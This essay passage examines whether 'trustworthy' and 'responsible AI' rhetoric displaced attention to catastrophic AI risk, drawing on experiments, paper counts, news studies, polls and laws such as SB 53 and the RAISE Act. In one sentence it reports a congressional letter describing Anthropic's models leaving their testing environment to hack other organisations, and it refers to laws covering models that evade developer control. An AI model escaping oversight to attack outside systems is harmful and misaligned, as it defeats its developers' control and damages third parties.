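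"Reliable" is a reassuring word too, and the experiment had no group without a label, so both words could have calmed people equally. The experiment also measured drivers' attitudes, not support for laws.

Voluntary pledges may weaken support for regulation more than adjectives do. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a working paper the year before, Malhotra and colleagues had found the effect only when nearly all companies took part.

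This experiment comes closest to testing the suspicion about responsible AI, and its participants included officials. AI companies have also made joint pledges of this kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 companies that gave commitments to the US government in 2023 and treats voluntary action as central to much of the world's AI policy. But many statements of AI principles, unlike an environmental programme, don't commit a company to doing anything. Some AI pledges, such as those companies made in Seoul, also concern catastrophic risk directly. If a pledge to manage catastrophic risk weakens demand for a law on it, that is not a case of one concern crowding out another.

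A better test could build on the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to choose between pairs of proposals that differed in several features at once. These included whether the proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. If researchers added a feature for the proposal's name, such as "trustworthy AI" or a neutral title, they could measure how the wording affects support for rules on the most capable models, including among officials.

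### Counting papers, articles and speeches

Observational counts cover more material than experiments, but they cannot isolate the effect of a phrase. In one such count, Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, though their number grew from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences expanded.

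In 2020, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by more than nine to one, which is consistent with crowding out. But safety research then grew 38-fold while ethics research nearly quadrupled. At the technical conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%, so Silva may be right about displacement there.

Nearly three-quarters of the new safety papers concern interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, topics that are not obviously about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling untrusted models, deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. This count understates the interest in such dangers, because each paper has just one main topic and a study of a model's inner workings may be meant to catch deception. But it confirms that readers can infer little from a research programme's "safety"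 label about how much of its work concerns losing control of AI.

AI safety and AI ethics draw on mostly different people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of 6,442 papers, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. This makes either field less likely to take researchers directly from the other, although universities and funders still choose between them.

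There is little funding data to compare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of the main arguments for existential risk, mentions that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on that risk. That sum makes it hard to argue that the cause was short of money, but nobody knows what donors would have given if there had been no talk of "trustworthy AI".

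ChatGPT's release in November 2022 increased news coverage of AI so much that nearly every AI topic gained space, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Long-term risks could therefore have received a smaller share of coverage even though more articles discussed them.

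Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned risks to society, mainly lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, which somewhat understates coverage of catastrophic risk because Allaham and colleagues counted instructions for biological weapons under "content safety". Journalists evidently preferred subjects closer to their readers' lives, and did not need the vocabulary of responsible AI to do so.

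It is harder to tell whether one concern crowds out another in legislatures. Mentions of AI in the US Congress and the UK Parliament were still rising in 2020, according to Stanford HAI, but the totals do not separate catastrophic risk from other AI topics. A blog post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, tried to do this for the current Congress by having one language model search for every member's public statements and another score them. It found roughly 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, fewer than one in 25, and some of those worried only about losing a race to China. The post's author warns that the scores are noisy. Even so, most members seem to have said little about the subject several years after ChatGPT's release, when "trustworthy AI" was no longer the only phrase available.

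Some of the exceptions were emphatic. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether, if any country lost control of its systems, that could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

### What the public worries about

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how they feel about AI in daily life, without mentioning catastrophe. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has hardly changed since and was again 52% in June 2026.

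Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released in September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Our World in Data repeated the figure in November, in a comparison of five surveys that all found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The wording "could potentially" makes it easy to agree, and only 38% were very concerned. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Both could be catastrophic, but only the second is about control of AI. In the same survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

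These numbers would be much lower if eight years of reassuring language had convinced the public. But they cannot show what people thought between 2018 and 2022, because pollsters such as IBM's asked about bias and regulation instead.

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Talk of responsible AI reached both groups, so it cannot easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Democrats were also much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, by 53% to 29%, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This pattern is consistent with the view, argued in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, that one worry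 about AI tends to bring others with it.

Concern does not always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce a lasting movement. They say people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to imagine exponential growth, whereas lost jobs and damaged mental health are easy to picture. If a politician heard little from voters about loss of control, the reason may have been human psychology rather than a trade association's vocabulary.

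There is little evidence on officials themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier survey of American policymakers about AI, which asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles.

### Laws and votes

American states offer the clearest legal test outside Europe. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered large models without considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. Newsom thus used the narrow meaning of "risk-based" regulation, which judges risk by how a system is used, to justify stopping a law on catastrophic risk.

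In September 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier bill, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 requires less than the vetoed bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

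That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which addresses similar dangers. Its name stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education, so its sponsors evidently saw no conflict between the language of responsible AI and rules for the most dangerous models. Silva cites both governors' offices as evidence that policy now focuses more on catastrophic risk.

More drastic proposals followed in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Such bills seldom become law, but ControlAI used the same method as industry's intermediaries, who also supply legislators with finished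 texts.

Events seem to have influenced American lawmakers more than phrases did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links a wave of proposals from both parties to cyber incidents that raised fears of developers losing control of their models. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked for hearings after Anthropic's models left their testing environment to hack other organisations, and warned of "a much larger catastrophe".

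Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly. However, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, had already lost his primary. The campaign issues were mostly everyday harms, yet the result also strengthened people who want rules on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one concern crowds out the other.

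### The years before ChatGPT

Crowding out is most plausible between 2018 and 2022, when public bodies were choosing their definitions. Concern about catastrophe already existed. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Few official texts reflected this concern, and the EU expert group cut most of its passage on long-term risks.

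Early definitions can last. The EU's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models later. A proposal that had covered dangerous abilities from the start might have produced enforceable duties sooner, and even a year or two matters when the technology moves this fast. This way of thinking has also spread. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that policy reports by US state committees present AI as unavoidable and regulation as a way to reduce its risks, which leaves little room to ask whether anyone should build a particular system. The sudden rise in attention after 2022 doesn't refute this, because a shock as large as ChatGPT's release could have overcome a real obstacle.

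The main argument against crowding out is that officials had little reason to act on catastrophic risk in those years, whatever words they used. The language models of 2019 could write only a few passable paragraphs. A median estimate of 5% also means the typical researcher thought disaster unlikely, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects many arguments for ignoring the risk, including that long-term worries would distract from present misuse. But scepticism alone cannot explain the low attention, because it persisted after attention rose. A House of Lords Library briefing notes that experts still disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk. The biggest change after 2022 was in the models' abilities.

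Rules on catastrophe also probably would not have been stronger in a world without "trustworthy AI". The most likely alternative in 2019 was probably no AI law at all. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the EU's project had given it a draft law, the beginnings of a regulator and several years of negotiating experience. Lawmakers could add duties for the most capable models to a text they were already amending. The US Congress had no such text, and its members were still introducing bills in late 2026.
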